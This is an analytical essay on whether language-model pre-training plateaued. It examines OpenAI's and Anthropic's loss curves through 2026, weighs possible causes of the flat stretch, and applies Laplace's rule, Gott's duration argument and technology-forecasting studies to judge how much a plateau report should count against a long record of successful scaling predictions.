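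Companies also have a strong incentive to find replacements. When one method starts to yield smaller gains, they move money and researchers to others, so a widely believed warning of a stall can help prevent it. But a replacement may stall too. The same commenter doubts that post-training will scale as pre-training has, since reinforcement learning can be unstable and hard to apply to more complex tasks. Among these eleven claims, reasoning models are the only clear case of a replacement keeping progress going, and a forecaster can't estimate from one case how often replacements will arrive in time.

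## Diagnosing a plateau: OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves

From March 2023 to December 2025, the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models hardly moved, with one exception, and then it fell steeply in 2026. OpenAI published the figures only after the plateau ended, so a forecaster can compare what people believed at the time with the actual losses.

### From Orion to GPT-4.5

In November 2024, Bloomberg and The Information reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all disappointed with their recent large training runs. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, written the following month, summarizes the details. A coming version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was late, and the company's website no longer listed it for release that year. OpenAI's new model, Orion, was better than earlier ones, but the improvement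 was far smaller than that from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

A scaling law would have predicted a smaller gain from GPT-4 to Orion than from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-4 used about 60 times as much compute as GPT-3, while outside estimates put Orion's compute at nearly ten times GPT-4's. If each tenfold increase removes 30% of the reducible loss, as in earlier examples, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 removes 47% of it. The step to Orion then removes 30% of the rest, so the loss falls about a third as much. The report about Orion was therefore consistent with the scaling law holding exactly.

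SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, disputed the idea that the runs had gone badly. According to Understanding AI, SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus and that the model had scaled as it should. Anthropic kept it back and used it to generate synthetic data and judge answers while training the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so if it could pass most of a large model's ability on to a small one, it had little reason to sell the large one. Neither the press nor SemiAnalysis gave a loss figure or a forecast to compare one with.

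OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Its developers said the scaling laws had held, but they didn't publish the predicted or measured loss. The measured figure came out 21 months later.

### The losses by date

The test text behind OpenAI's figures is a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The values to three decimal places below are those that 机器之心 reports:

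| OpenAI model | Date | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

GPT-5.2, from December 2025, was still close to GPT-4. Raschka wrote that the chart supports his view that pre-training is not plateauing. The chart does show that the plateau ended, but it also plainly shows that there was one when the models are ordered by release date.

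In their post for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted the loss with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 reports METR's range for the speed-up as roughly 4 to 10 times.

The slower line makes the plateau look less flat than it was, because it includes the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. From GPT-4 to o3, released 25 months later, the loss fell by about 0.008, or 0.004 a year. The fit also has four free constants (a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break) and only about a dozen points to determine them. Some of those points are probably not separate observations of pre-training. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimals, as one would expect if OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o's base model.

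METR sensibly left the internal model out of the fit. OpenAI's chart places released models at their release dates, but an unreleased model can only be placed at its evaluation date, which comes earlier in a model's development. The internal model's loss was 0.029 below that of GPT-6.2 Astra, about ten weeks of progress at the faster rate. Including it would have made the recent slope steeper, partly because it would have been plotted by evaluation date instead of release date.

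Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on 4 December. Only its shape can be compared with OpenAI's. The yearly rates here are simple arithmetic on the losses that 机器之心 reports:

| Period | Anthropic's loss at start and end | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 (Claude 1) to June 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.313 to 0.279 | 0.027 |
| June 2024 to February 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 0.279 to 0.279 | 0 |
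| February 2025 to April 2026 (Mythos Preview) | 0.279 to 0.250 | 0.025 |
| April to November 2026 (unreleased internal model) | 0.250 to 0.225 | 0.043 |

Anthropic's curve turns sharply downwards in 2026, as 机器之心 describes, only if one counts unreleased models, which are plotted at an earlier stage in their lives than released ones. The best released model, Fable 5.2, had a loss of 0.237. If it came out in September, as the same article reports, the loss of Anthropic's released models fell by about 0.03 a year from April, hardly faster than before. So Anthropic's loss fell fairly steadily, apart from a pause of about eight months while it released models of one size. The long plateau and sudden drop are mostly in OpenAI's curve.

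Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, at 0.819, adds one more point on OpenAI's scale.

### What each cause would look like

A flat stretch in a chart of loss by date can have several causes, and they leave different traces elsewhere:

| Possible cause | What else one would observe |
|---|---|
| The law failed | A larger run with an unchanged recipe misses the forecast from smaller runs, and better tuning doesn't close the gap |
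| Developers used less compute | Loss still falls when plotted against compute |
| A large run went wrong | A repaired run with the same compute has a lower loss |
| Data ran short | Models go through the same text many times, and companies that use the same sources stall together |
| The floor is near | Losses of different developers on the same text converge, and no recipe gets below them |
| Effort moved to post-training | Capability keeps rising while companies reuse old base models or train smaller ones |
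| The measurement misleads | The shape changes with a different text, tokenizer or choice of dates |

These causes can also act together. A shortage of data, for example, would give a company a reason to move its effort to post-training.

### How close the floor is

The floor is the easiest cause to test here. It can't be near 0.90 for this text, because MAI-2 reached 0.819 and OpenAI's internal model reached 0.732. GPT-4.5's loss had already ruled out a floor of 0.90 in February 2025, but nobody outside OpenAI knew that loss.

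That says little about where the floor is, and OpenAI writes that it doesn't know how much of the text is inherently unpredictable. The answer matters a great deal for the next step. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70, into the range where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities, could be routine or nearly impossible:

| Assumed floor | Reducible loss at 0.76 | Share removed by a fall to 0.70 | Effective compute needed |
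|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 8% | 1.7 times |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 13% | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 23% | 5.4 times |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 38% | 21 times |
| 0.68 | 0.08 | 75% | 7,700 times |

The last column again assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute removes 30% of the reducible loss. That rate comes from web text and a 2022 training recipe, so the column is useful for comparing loss floors but much less useful for forecasting the compute required.

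How much progress the 2026 drop in loss represents also depends on the floor. Going from o3's 0.902 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 takes about 6 times the effective compute if the floor is 0.3, and about 58 times if it is 0.6. METR's straight lines don't account for this. On a chart of raw loss, progress at a constant rate looks slower as the loss nears the floor, so a steepening like OpenAI's would, if anything, understate how much progress sped up.

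If OpenAI's loss stalls again, say at 0.69, we won't be able to tell from the chart alone whether the company has reached the floor. Comparing different companies' losses on the same test texts would help. If Microsoft, OpenAI and others all ended up within a hundredth of each other on the same code, despite different recipes and budgets, that would be good evidence of a floor. So far their losses are far apart.

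### Smaller runs and the move to post-training

OpenAI's loss curve most likely plateaued because the company stopped training much larger base models for a while and put its effort elsewhere. GPT-5's smaller pre-training run fits this explanation. GPT-4.5 does too, since it is the only model on the plateau that outsiders believe had much more compute than GPT-4, and the only one whose loss was clearly lower.

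Capability kept rising during the plateau, as we would expect if effort had moved to post-training. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's score rose from 136.6 with o1-mini in September 2024 to 147.1 with o3 seven months later, while its loss barely changed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the speed-up in the index to April 2024 and notes a similar one in October 2024 in METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete. OpenAI's first reasoning models came out between those dates. The match is rough, but the dates of the speed-ups are estimated from a few noisy scores, so they are imprecise.

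The two companies also sped up at different times. In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist breaks the index down by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic sped up because it made the same move to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year later. METR instead attributes most of the speed-up to AI assistance, and the scores alone can't show which explanation is right. But a barrier that stopped pre-training everywhere at once would not easily explain why the companies changed pace a year apart.

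A company's shift in effort doesn't show why it made the shift. OpenAI might have moved to reasoning because reinforcement learning offered larger gains for the same effort, or because its larger pre-training runs had disappointed. Either would produce a flat loss and rising scores. OpenAI then went back to pre-training and got a large improvement. This is some evidence for the first explanation, since a company that had found pre-training exhausted would have had little reason to return to it.

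gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, explains the whole curve this way, in reply to METR's post. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years. Around March 2026, close to METR's break, came a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so there was time for another one between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. On this account OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and used computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but thinks METR should have treated this as the explanation to beat.

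That is a reasonable starting point, and it fits OpenAI's own account of the fall.

The two readings imply different losses in 2027, because a backlog can only be used once. If METR's faster rate continued from the internal model's 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 around February 2027. At the earlier rate, it would get there in spring 2028. A quick fall would be evidence for a lasting acceleration, particularly since OpenAI reports that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

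The word "failed" leaves open whether OpenAI tried larger runs that went wrong. *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs* repeats rumours of such problems at other companies. Meta's Llama 4 supposedly disappointed because, during training, the choice of which parts of the network processed a token could depend on later tokens, which a model can't see when it generates text. Google's Gemini 2 Pro reportedly had a related problem. These rumours are unconfirmed, but a broken run would look just like a failure of the scaling law to anyone who saw only its loss.

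### Whether data ran short

If text is running short, companies that draw on the same web should be affected at about the same time. Between March 2023 and the middle of 2024, OpenAI's loss fell by less than 1% while Anthropic's fell by 11%. This is only moderate evidence against a common shortage, because Anthropic may have been catching up. We can't tell, since its losses can't be compared with OpenAI's.

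The fall in 2026 is stronger evidence. OpenAI's loss dropped by more than it had in the previous three years, though the web hadn't suddenly grown, so data can't have been a hard limit at 0.90. It may still have been a temporary limit that OpenAI overcame by rewriting web pages, generating code that programs could check or collecting text from its own products. Outsiders can't tell without knowing how many tokens each model trained on, how many of them were new and how many came from other models.

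### Whether the law held

GPT-4.5 allows a rough test of the law, and it fits the law less well than its developers' statement suggests. It used nearly ten times GPT-4's compute, which by Chinchilla's formula should remove about 30% of the reducible loss. Its loss was only about 0.034 lower than GPT-4's, which is 6% of the reducible loss if the irreducible loss is 0.3, and 11% if it is 0.6.

This doesn't show that the law failed, because OpenAI's small runs may have predicted 0.876 exactly. Loss on its code may fall more slowly with compute than loss on web text does. The compute figure is also an estimate from outside OpenAI. But only OpenAI has seen the comparison behind the claim that the law held.

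The later models are hard to place on the same curve. If the reducible loss had kept falling with compute at the rate it did from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, reaching GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would have taken about 7,600 times GPT-4.5's compute with a floor of 0.3, or 44,000 times with a floor of 0.6. At the growth rate Second Thoughts estimated, nearly fivefold a year, the world's AI computing capacity grew only about 16-fold between the releases of GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so larger runs with the old recipe can't have produced the fall. Either GPT-4.5 did unusually badly on this text, or OpenAI's recipe improved enormously afterwards.

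Anthropic's experience makes a better recipe quite plausible. Most of its 2026 models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, yet their losses still fell. According to 机器之心, Kaplan writes that algorithms have improved so quickly that training compute is now a much worse indicator of a model's capability than loss is. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, though it would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

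### Doubts about the measurement

Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has only a little held-out data.

A small test set adds noise, but probably not enough to explain the fall of 0.14 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Suppose the set has 100,000 tokens and the difference between two models' losses has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats across tokens. Tokens in the same file are related, so suppose also that the set is worth only 1,000 independent ones. The difference between the two average losses then has a standard error of 0.016. These numbers are invented and rather pessimistic, but even with them the fall is about nine times the standard error. The models on the plateau differ by only a few thousandths,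 which is less than the standard error, so a test set this small could hide a slow improvement among them.

The change of tokenizer raises a more serious doubt. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and from GPT-4o onwards OpenAI used o200k, which has a larger vocabulary. thezvi passes on a concern that the chart may not correct for the switch. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, an equally good model has a loss per token about 5% higher. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would then be about 0.96 with the new tokenizer, and the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4o would be about 0.05 instead of 0.006.

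That would turn the first part of the plateau into a fairly ordinary decline. Getting from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra at the old rate would then take 50 to 120 times as much compute, which is still too much for larger runs alone. But it wouldn't affect the stretch from GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, as long as those models share a tokenizer. A plateau of about a year and a half would remain, followed by the same drop.

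Measuring loss only on code could distort the curve in either direction. GPT-4.5 might have improved more on general text than its 0.876 suggests, and the models of 2026 might have improved less. A developer who puts more code into the training mixture will lower the model's loss on code, perhaps while making it worse at predicting other text. Raschka lists the share of code among the unglamorous choices that may still bring gains. OpenAI chose this text because the company relies on it most to track its own progress, but concedes that predicting code is a poor proxy for the abilities of models as old as GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI could resolve much of this doubt by publishing the same chart for books or web pages.

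A fixed snapshot of a company's code may also become easier to predict for reasons unrelated to general ability. Parts of it may resemble code that later models trained on, or earlier OpenAI models may have written some of it. MAI-2 is a partial check, because Microsoft presumably didn't train it on OpenAI's internal code, and it still reached 0.819, well below any loss on the plateau. But its result doesn't rule out these explanations for the further fall to 0.761 and 0.732.

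Plotting loss by release date can make a plateau look longer than the period when pre-training was stuck, because a product released in December 2025 can use a base model from a year or more earlier. In August 2026, Anthropic had an internal model with nearly the same loss as Fable 5.2, which it released later. February 2026 is therefore roughly when OpenAI's better base models began to reach customers, and the research behind them was older. Plotting loss against training FLOP instead, as Raschka requested, would fix this problem and also test the scaling law.

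The steep fall in 2026 is probably real, given its size, MAI-2's result and the mathematical problems that OpenAI's models began to solve. Exactly how flat the preceding years were is much less certain, and so is METR's ratio of seven, which depends on it.

### What a forecaster could have concluded at the time

At the end of 2024, the available evidence consisted of press reports, a rebuttal from SemiAnalysis and several small models that had overtaken larger ones. A careful forecaster could have concluded from this that large new base models would be rarer and less impressive in 2025 than many people expected, and that companies were finding cheaper ways to improve their products. There was no good reason to conclude that the scaling law had failed, because no public source compared measured loss with predicted loss.

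Caputo (2025) wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, a draft from that January, that pre-training "may be hitting a wall" and that companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. He was right that companies were making this shift, and that it mattered for legislation that assumes more pre-training is the path to more capable AI. But the shift didn't imply that pre-training was hitting a wall, though he hedged that claim.

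By the end of 2025, after GPT-4.5's lukewarm reception and GPT-5's smaller pre-training run, a forecaster could have said with some confidence that OpenAI's pre-training had stalled in practice. The cause was still unclear. If OpenAI had merely stopped building larger base models, its loss would fall once it started again, but not if larger models no longer helped much.

Even someone with OpenAI's private figures would have underestimated the fall in loss. Extending METR's slower line from about 0.90 gives 0.88 for November 2026. A forecaster who correctly expected OpenAI to return to large runs, and assumed one with ten times GPT-4.5's compute, would have extended the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and predicted about 0.85. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761. The second forecaster would have had a good reason to expect a fall, but would still have missed most of it.

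Because of that gap, the fall doesn't show that the scaling law held. A scaling law predicts how more compute changes the loss under a fixed recipe, and OpenAI changed the recipe after what it says were years of research. The new recipe could have lowered the loss this much even if the old one had stopped scaling in 2024. The fall does refute the idea that pre-training had reached a permanent limit near 0.90. To test the law, we would need OpenAI to publish the losses it predicted from small runs for GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, along with the compute used to train each model.

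## Weighing a long streak against a sign of plateau

Researchers have used scaling laws to make a series of accurate predictions, but reports occasionally appear that progress has stalled. Neither fact settles what will happen next, so a forecaster has to weigh them together. Probability theory offers several ways to do this, each of which gives a definite number but rests on assumptions that only partly fit scaling laws.

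### Counting successes

In the 18th century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has always risen. His answer, the rule of succession, assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success and that, before the first trial, every chance from 0 to 1 was equally plausible. After s successes in n trials, the probability that the next one succeeds is

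(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Ten successes in ten trials give 11/12, or 92%. The formula works as though one success and one failure had come before the first real trial, so it never reaches 100%.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, apart from sharing the same chance of success. If the ten trials amount to only three independent tests, because one team ran several of them with the same methods, the rule gives 4/5, or 80%. The published loss forecasts probably amount to about five independent trials, which gives 6/7, or 86%. Counting the independent trials correctly matters more than adding new ones, since ten more independent successes would only raise the estimate from 92% to 95%.

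The starting assumption matters less. Someone who thinks methods of this kind tend to work either nearly always or hardly ever can use (s + ½) / (n + 1) instead, which gives 95% for ten successes and 88% for three.

High confidence in the next prediction doesn't justify equally high confidence in a long series of them. By Laplace's rule, after s successes in a row, the probability that the next k trials all succeed is (s + 1) / (s + k + 1). After ten successes, the chance that the next ten predictions all succeed is 11/21, or about 52%.

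### Why a larger run is not just another trial

Laplace's rule applies only if the order of the trials carries no information. Training runs don't meet this condition, because each record-breaking run goes beyond the range of the earlier ones.

Bertrand Russell illustrated the danger in 1912 with a chicken whose owner feeds it every day and finally wrings its neck. After 100 meals, the rule of succession gives the chicken a 99% chance of another. But each meal also fattens the chicken and brings its slaughter closer, so the risk grows over time.

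Larger training runs may become riskier in a similar way, because they use more of the available text and put more strain on hardware and numerical methods. A success at 10²⁵ FLOP is therefore good evidence about a run of 3 × 10²⁵ but much weaker evidence about one of 10²⁸. A simple correction is to treat each further factor of ten in compute as a separate trial. If the law has a 92% chance of holding in each trial, it has a 78% chance of holding through three and 61% through six. These estimates are too optimistic if the risk rises with scale.

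A second problem is deciding which pattern the successes support. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this in 1955 with an invented colour, "grue". An emerald is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions imply different colours for the first emerald examined after the date, and counting emeralds can't show which is right. Goodman proposed preferring terms that people had already used successfully in past predictions.

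The history of language models up to 2023 fitted three patterns: loss fell with compute along a smooth curve, each much larger base model made a much better product, and developers always found some way to improve their best models. In 2025 the second pattern broke while the third continued, as GPT-4.5 disappointed many users and smaller reasoning models overtook it. Outsiders still can't check whether GPT-4.5's loss followed the first pattern. Anyone who had predicted only that "the streak will continue" could have meant any of the three.

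### Estimating how long a trend will last from its age

Duration arguments use only how long something has already lasted. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the best-known version in *Nature* in 1993. He had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. If nothing was special about the moment of his visit, there was a 50% chance that he had come during the middle half of the wall's life. In that case, the wall's remaining life would be between one third and three times its current age, or between 2⅔ and 24 years. The wall fell 20 years after his visit.

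Under Gott's assumption, something of age *a* has a probability of *a* / (*a* + *t*) of lasting another *t* years. This is nearly the same as Laplace's formula for a series of successes, with years in place of trials. Under both, the chance of doubling the present record is about one half.

The Lindy effect is the related idea that the longer certain things have survived, the longer their expected remaining life. This is true when the chance of reaching a given age falls as a power of that age. Gott's formula is the special case in which the power is one. If the power is two, the chance of doubling the present age is only a quarter.

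Both arguments need a starting date, and scaling laws have several plausible ones:

| Start of the trend | Age at the end of 2026 | Chance of lasting two more years, by Gott's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 7 years | 78% |
| Hestness and colleagues, 2017 | 9 years | 82% |
| Cortes and colleagues, 1993 | 33 years | 94% |

The physicist Carlton Caves objected in 2000 that Gott's rule leaves out what people already know about the thing it is applied to. He offered to bet Gott that none of six dogs, all more than ten years old, would live to twice its age, and Gott declined. Gott's rule gives each dog an even chance of reaching that age, but anyone who knows how long dogs live would expect Caves to win.

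The objection applies to some claims about scaling much more than to others. Yearly growth in training compute depends on limited supplies of money, chips and electricity, and becomes harder to sustain as runs get larger, so a long streak is weaker evidence that it will continue. The relation between compute and loss under a fixed recipe has no known lifespan, so an argument from its record is more reasonable. Even then, Gott's argument assumes that the forecaster asks at a random moment, which is rarely true, because forecasters tend to ask whether scaling is over just after something has gone wrong. Duration arguments are a sensible starting point for someone who knows nothing else, but forecasters usually have other evidence.

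### How often technology trends break

Other technologies provide a broader base rate. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas on the costs of 62 technologies, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They fitted each formula to the data up to a past date, then compared its forecasts with the actual costs after that date.

Two of the best formulas performed almost equally well. Under a generalised form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, cost falls as a power of cumulative production, the total amount made so far. Moore's law therefore resembles a chart of loss by date, and Wright's law resembles a scaling law. The two gave similar forecasts because production of nearly every technology grew exponentially, and when it does, the formulas describe the same curve. Only an interruption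 in production could have clearly distinguished their forecasts, and the data contained few interruptions.

Pre-training had such an interruption when OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor. A forecast by date could then fail even if the forecast by compute was right. Before an interruption, agreement between the two forecasts adds little evidence that either is right. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts by date with forecasts by cumulative production, and reports that when one overpredicts, the other usually does too, by a similar amount.

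Errors grow steadily with the forecast horizon. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The expected error grew from a factor of two at 11 years to a factor of about five at 21.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for this growth. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If K is the standard deviation of the shocks, the variance of a forecast t years ahead, based on m past yearly changes, is

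K² · (t + t²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from not knowing the exact slope of the trend. They are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record goes back. The table gives the standard deviation of the error as a multiple of K:

| Years ahead | 6 past changes | 20 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 3.9 |

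A forecaster has about six annual changes to work with for language models since 2020. The real errors are probably larger than this formula predicts. When Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, the squared errors were about twice the predicted size, because a good or bad year tends to be followed by another like it. After a disappointing year, a forecaster should expect a shortfall the next year about 45% as large, by the estimate that best matched the errors, or about 24% as large, by their lower estimate. In their model, progress returns to the old rate the year after that but doesn't make up the lost ground.

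The same model gives the chance of a year without any progress in a trend that has not broken. The next table applies it to five of the technologies, treating the shocks as normally distributed:

| Technology | Typical yearly fall in cost | K | Chance of a year with no progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 2% |
| Hard disk drives | 44% | 0.32 | 3% |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 36% | 0.38 | 12% |
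| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 | 16% |
| Solar modules | 10% | 0.15 | 25% |

A flat year is therefore strong evidence of a break if the trend has been very regular, but weak evidence if it has been noisy. The cost of solar power had several flat years. Nagy and colleagues noted that it had recently risen, partly because materials had become more expensive, and that industry experts expected the rise to be brief. By 2013, according to Farmer and Lafond, modules cost $0.82 per watt, after falling an average of about 10% a year since 1980.

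Neither study gives the rate at which trends break. Farmer and Lafond write that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible, and their error estimates include the effect of the breaks in their data. But they started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the full period. This rule could have excluded a technology that improved for years and then got worse, so their sample probably makes trends look more durable than they are. Their forecasts more than 11 years ahead also tended to be slightly too optimistic.

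Some long trends have ended. The cost of building coal-fired power plants fell for decades, then began to rise around 1980. Dennard scaling, which Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974, lasted about thirty years. As engineers made transistors smaller, they could also lower the voltage, so a chip of a given size needed no more power even though it held more transistors and ran faster. By about 2005, transistors were so small that lowering the voltage further would have let too much current leak through them when they were off. Clock speeds stopped rising at 3 to 4 gigahertz, and manufacturers began to put several processors on each chip instead.

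Moore's law for transistor counts continued to hold after Dennard scaling ended, as it had after many earlier announcements that it was over. In 1999 Paul Packan, an Intel researcher, wrote in *Science* that the industry had no known solutions to several problems with shrinking transistors further. In 2002 the physicist Laszlo Kish argued that electrical noise could abruptly break the law within six to eight years. Clock speeds did stall in that period, mainly because of heat, but transistor counts kept rising. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, Moore's law held for more than 50 years. That figure is right only if we ignore an early change of slope. Moore first expected a doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years.

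Dennard scaling broke after thirty years, which is a rate of about 3% a year, or 8% over two and a half years. By coincidence, Laplace's rule gives about the same chance of failure, 1/12, after ten successes. One famous case is a poor sample, but 8% is a reasonable starting probability for a break in a long-standing relation.

### Updating on a plateau report

When a report of a plateau arrives, the forecaster should multiply the odds of a break by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable such a report is if there has been a break than if there hasn't. A probability of 8% means odds of 8 to 92. A report with a likelihood ratio of 4 changes them to 32 to 92, which is a probability of 26%. The result depends about as much on the starting probability as on the report:

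| Likelihood ratio | Starting from 8% (ten independent successes) | Starting from 14% (five) | Starting from 20% (three) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12% | 20% | 27% |
| 4 | 26% | 39% | 50% |
| 10 | 47% | 62% | 71% |

False alarms, meaning reports of a plateau in years without a break, lower the ratio. Suppose a break would lead to press reports of a plateau 90% of the time. If such reports appeared in only 9% of ordinary years, the ratio would be 10. If they appeared in 60%, it would be 1.5. The ratio is lower still for claims by well-known people. Every year from 2022 to 2026 brought at least one prominent claim that AI or scaling was slowing down, and nobody has shown that the scaling law failed in any of those years, so another such claim in 2027 would be almost no evidence that it had failed.

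A record of false alarms counts only against the kind of evidence that produced them, so a newspaper's mistakes don't make a laboratory's measurements less reliable. Suppose that a developer publishes a forecast before a run and the loss comes out 3% too high. Marin has three finished forecasts of this kind, all of which came within about 1% of the actual loss. With no false alarms in three trials, Laplace's rule gives a 1/5 chance of one on the next. If a real break in the scaling law would cause such a miss 80% of the time, the miss is four times as likely under a break as under an intact law. The short record limits how much even very good evidence can count until someone has ruled out the ordinary explanations. Suppose the developer then looks for bugs, tunes the model again and still can't close the gap. If only 8% of runs under an intact law would end like that, the ratio rises from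 4 to 10.

Several reports count separately only if they are independent. Two independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, raise a probability from 8% to 16%. If the second report repeats the first, the probability rises only to 12%. When Bloomberg and The Information both described disappointing training runs in November 2024, readers couldn't tell how much the two outlets' anonymous sources overlapped.

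The absence of a report is also evidence, but it can change confidence by a different amount than a report would. In the example with frequent press reports, a report raises the probability of a break from 8% to 12%, while a year without one lowers it to 2%. In the example with rare reports, a report raises it to 47%, while no report lowers it to 1%. The two changes cancel only on average, when each is weighted by its probability. *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* argues that people who became more confident in rapid progress with each success of pre-training should lose confidence to the same degree if it stalls, and compares this with Newton's third law. Taken literally, the comparison is wrong, because a long series of expected successes can build confidence in small steps and a single surprising failure can take away most of it.

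The post is still right in its main complaint that someone who treated each success as evidence can't dismiss a failure as irrelevant. A commenter's fair reply about how much to update is that pre-training doesn't have to scale forever to lead to human-level AI, as long as it gets models to the point where, with reinforcement learning, they can automate machine-learning research. A plateau just below that point would matter much more than one above it, and the gains made before a plateau don't disappear.

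### Matching the evidence to the claim

In practice the streak and the plateau reports rarely conflict, because they are mostly about different things. The confirmed predictions concern the scaling law, while most plateau reports concern the trajectory or the value of scaling. A single report can have a different likelihood ratio for each claim. The ratios in this table are rough judgements:

| Evidence | The law has failed | The loss of the best models has stalled | Scaling brings less capability than before |
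|---|---|---|---|
| A well-known person says AI has hit a wall | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| The press reports that a large run disappointed its developer | 1.5 | 3 | 2 |
| A company uses less pre-training compute than for its last model | 1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| AI does less well at real work than its benchmark scores suggest | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| A run misses a preregistered forecast, and better tuning doesn't help | 10 | 2 | 1 |

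Naam's comparison of benchmarks with work inside OpenAI and Google belongs in the fourth row. If he is right, a forecaster should expect less from a model with a given benchmark score, but has learned nothing about whether the next model's loss will match the scaling curve's prediction.

The starting probability of a break also differs between the scaling law and one company's loss plotted by date. An 8% chance may be reasonable for the law, but it is far too low for the company's loss. OpenAI's curve broke twice in about four years, flattening after March 2023 and turning steeply downwards in early 2026.

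Suppose that in November 2024 a forecaster saw an 8% chance that the law had failed and a 25% chance that OpenAI's loss would stall over the following year. The press reports would have raised the first figure to 12% and the second to 50%. The forecaster could then have said that the law probably still held but that there was an even chance of little progress in loss, and both statements would have looked sensible a year later. A forecaster who relied on the whole streak to predict OpenAI's loss would have been much too confident that it would fall. Treating the press reports as strong evidence against the law would have meant giving up on it for poor reasons.

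The claims aren't completely separate, because if the law failed, loss would also stall unless developers found a better recipe.

### When to trust the streak and when to trust the sign

The case for trusting the streak rests on hundreds of small runs as well as the handful of large predictions. Experience with other technologies also favours trends over opinions. Farmer and Lafond report that, for several decades, experts' forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the US were too low by a factor of about three. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* describes the poor record of the breakthrough technologies picked by MIT's *Technology Review*, and suggests that forecasters might do better by watching technologies that are already improving quickly. In Farmer and Lafond's tests, forecasts also became more accurate when they used more years of data, as expected if rates of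 improvement are fairly stable. A single disappointing model is weak evidence by comparison, and it usually has a harmless explanation.

Someone who trusts the sign can answer that most of this evidence comes from the range the trend has already covered, while the question is about the next step beyond it. The confirmed predictions share architectures, methods and sources of text, so they could all fail together. Every trend that depends on a growing input must slow down eventually, and the last reading before it does will look as good as the earlier ones. Recent evidence also deserves extra weight because one bad year tends to be followed by another. And a trend can end even after many wrong warnings. Chip designers had heard for years that shrinking transistors would soon stop bringing the usual benefits, and around 2005 one of the most important did stop.

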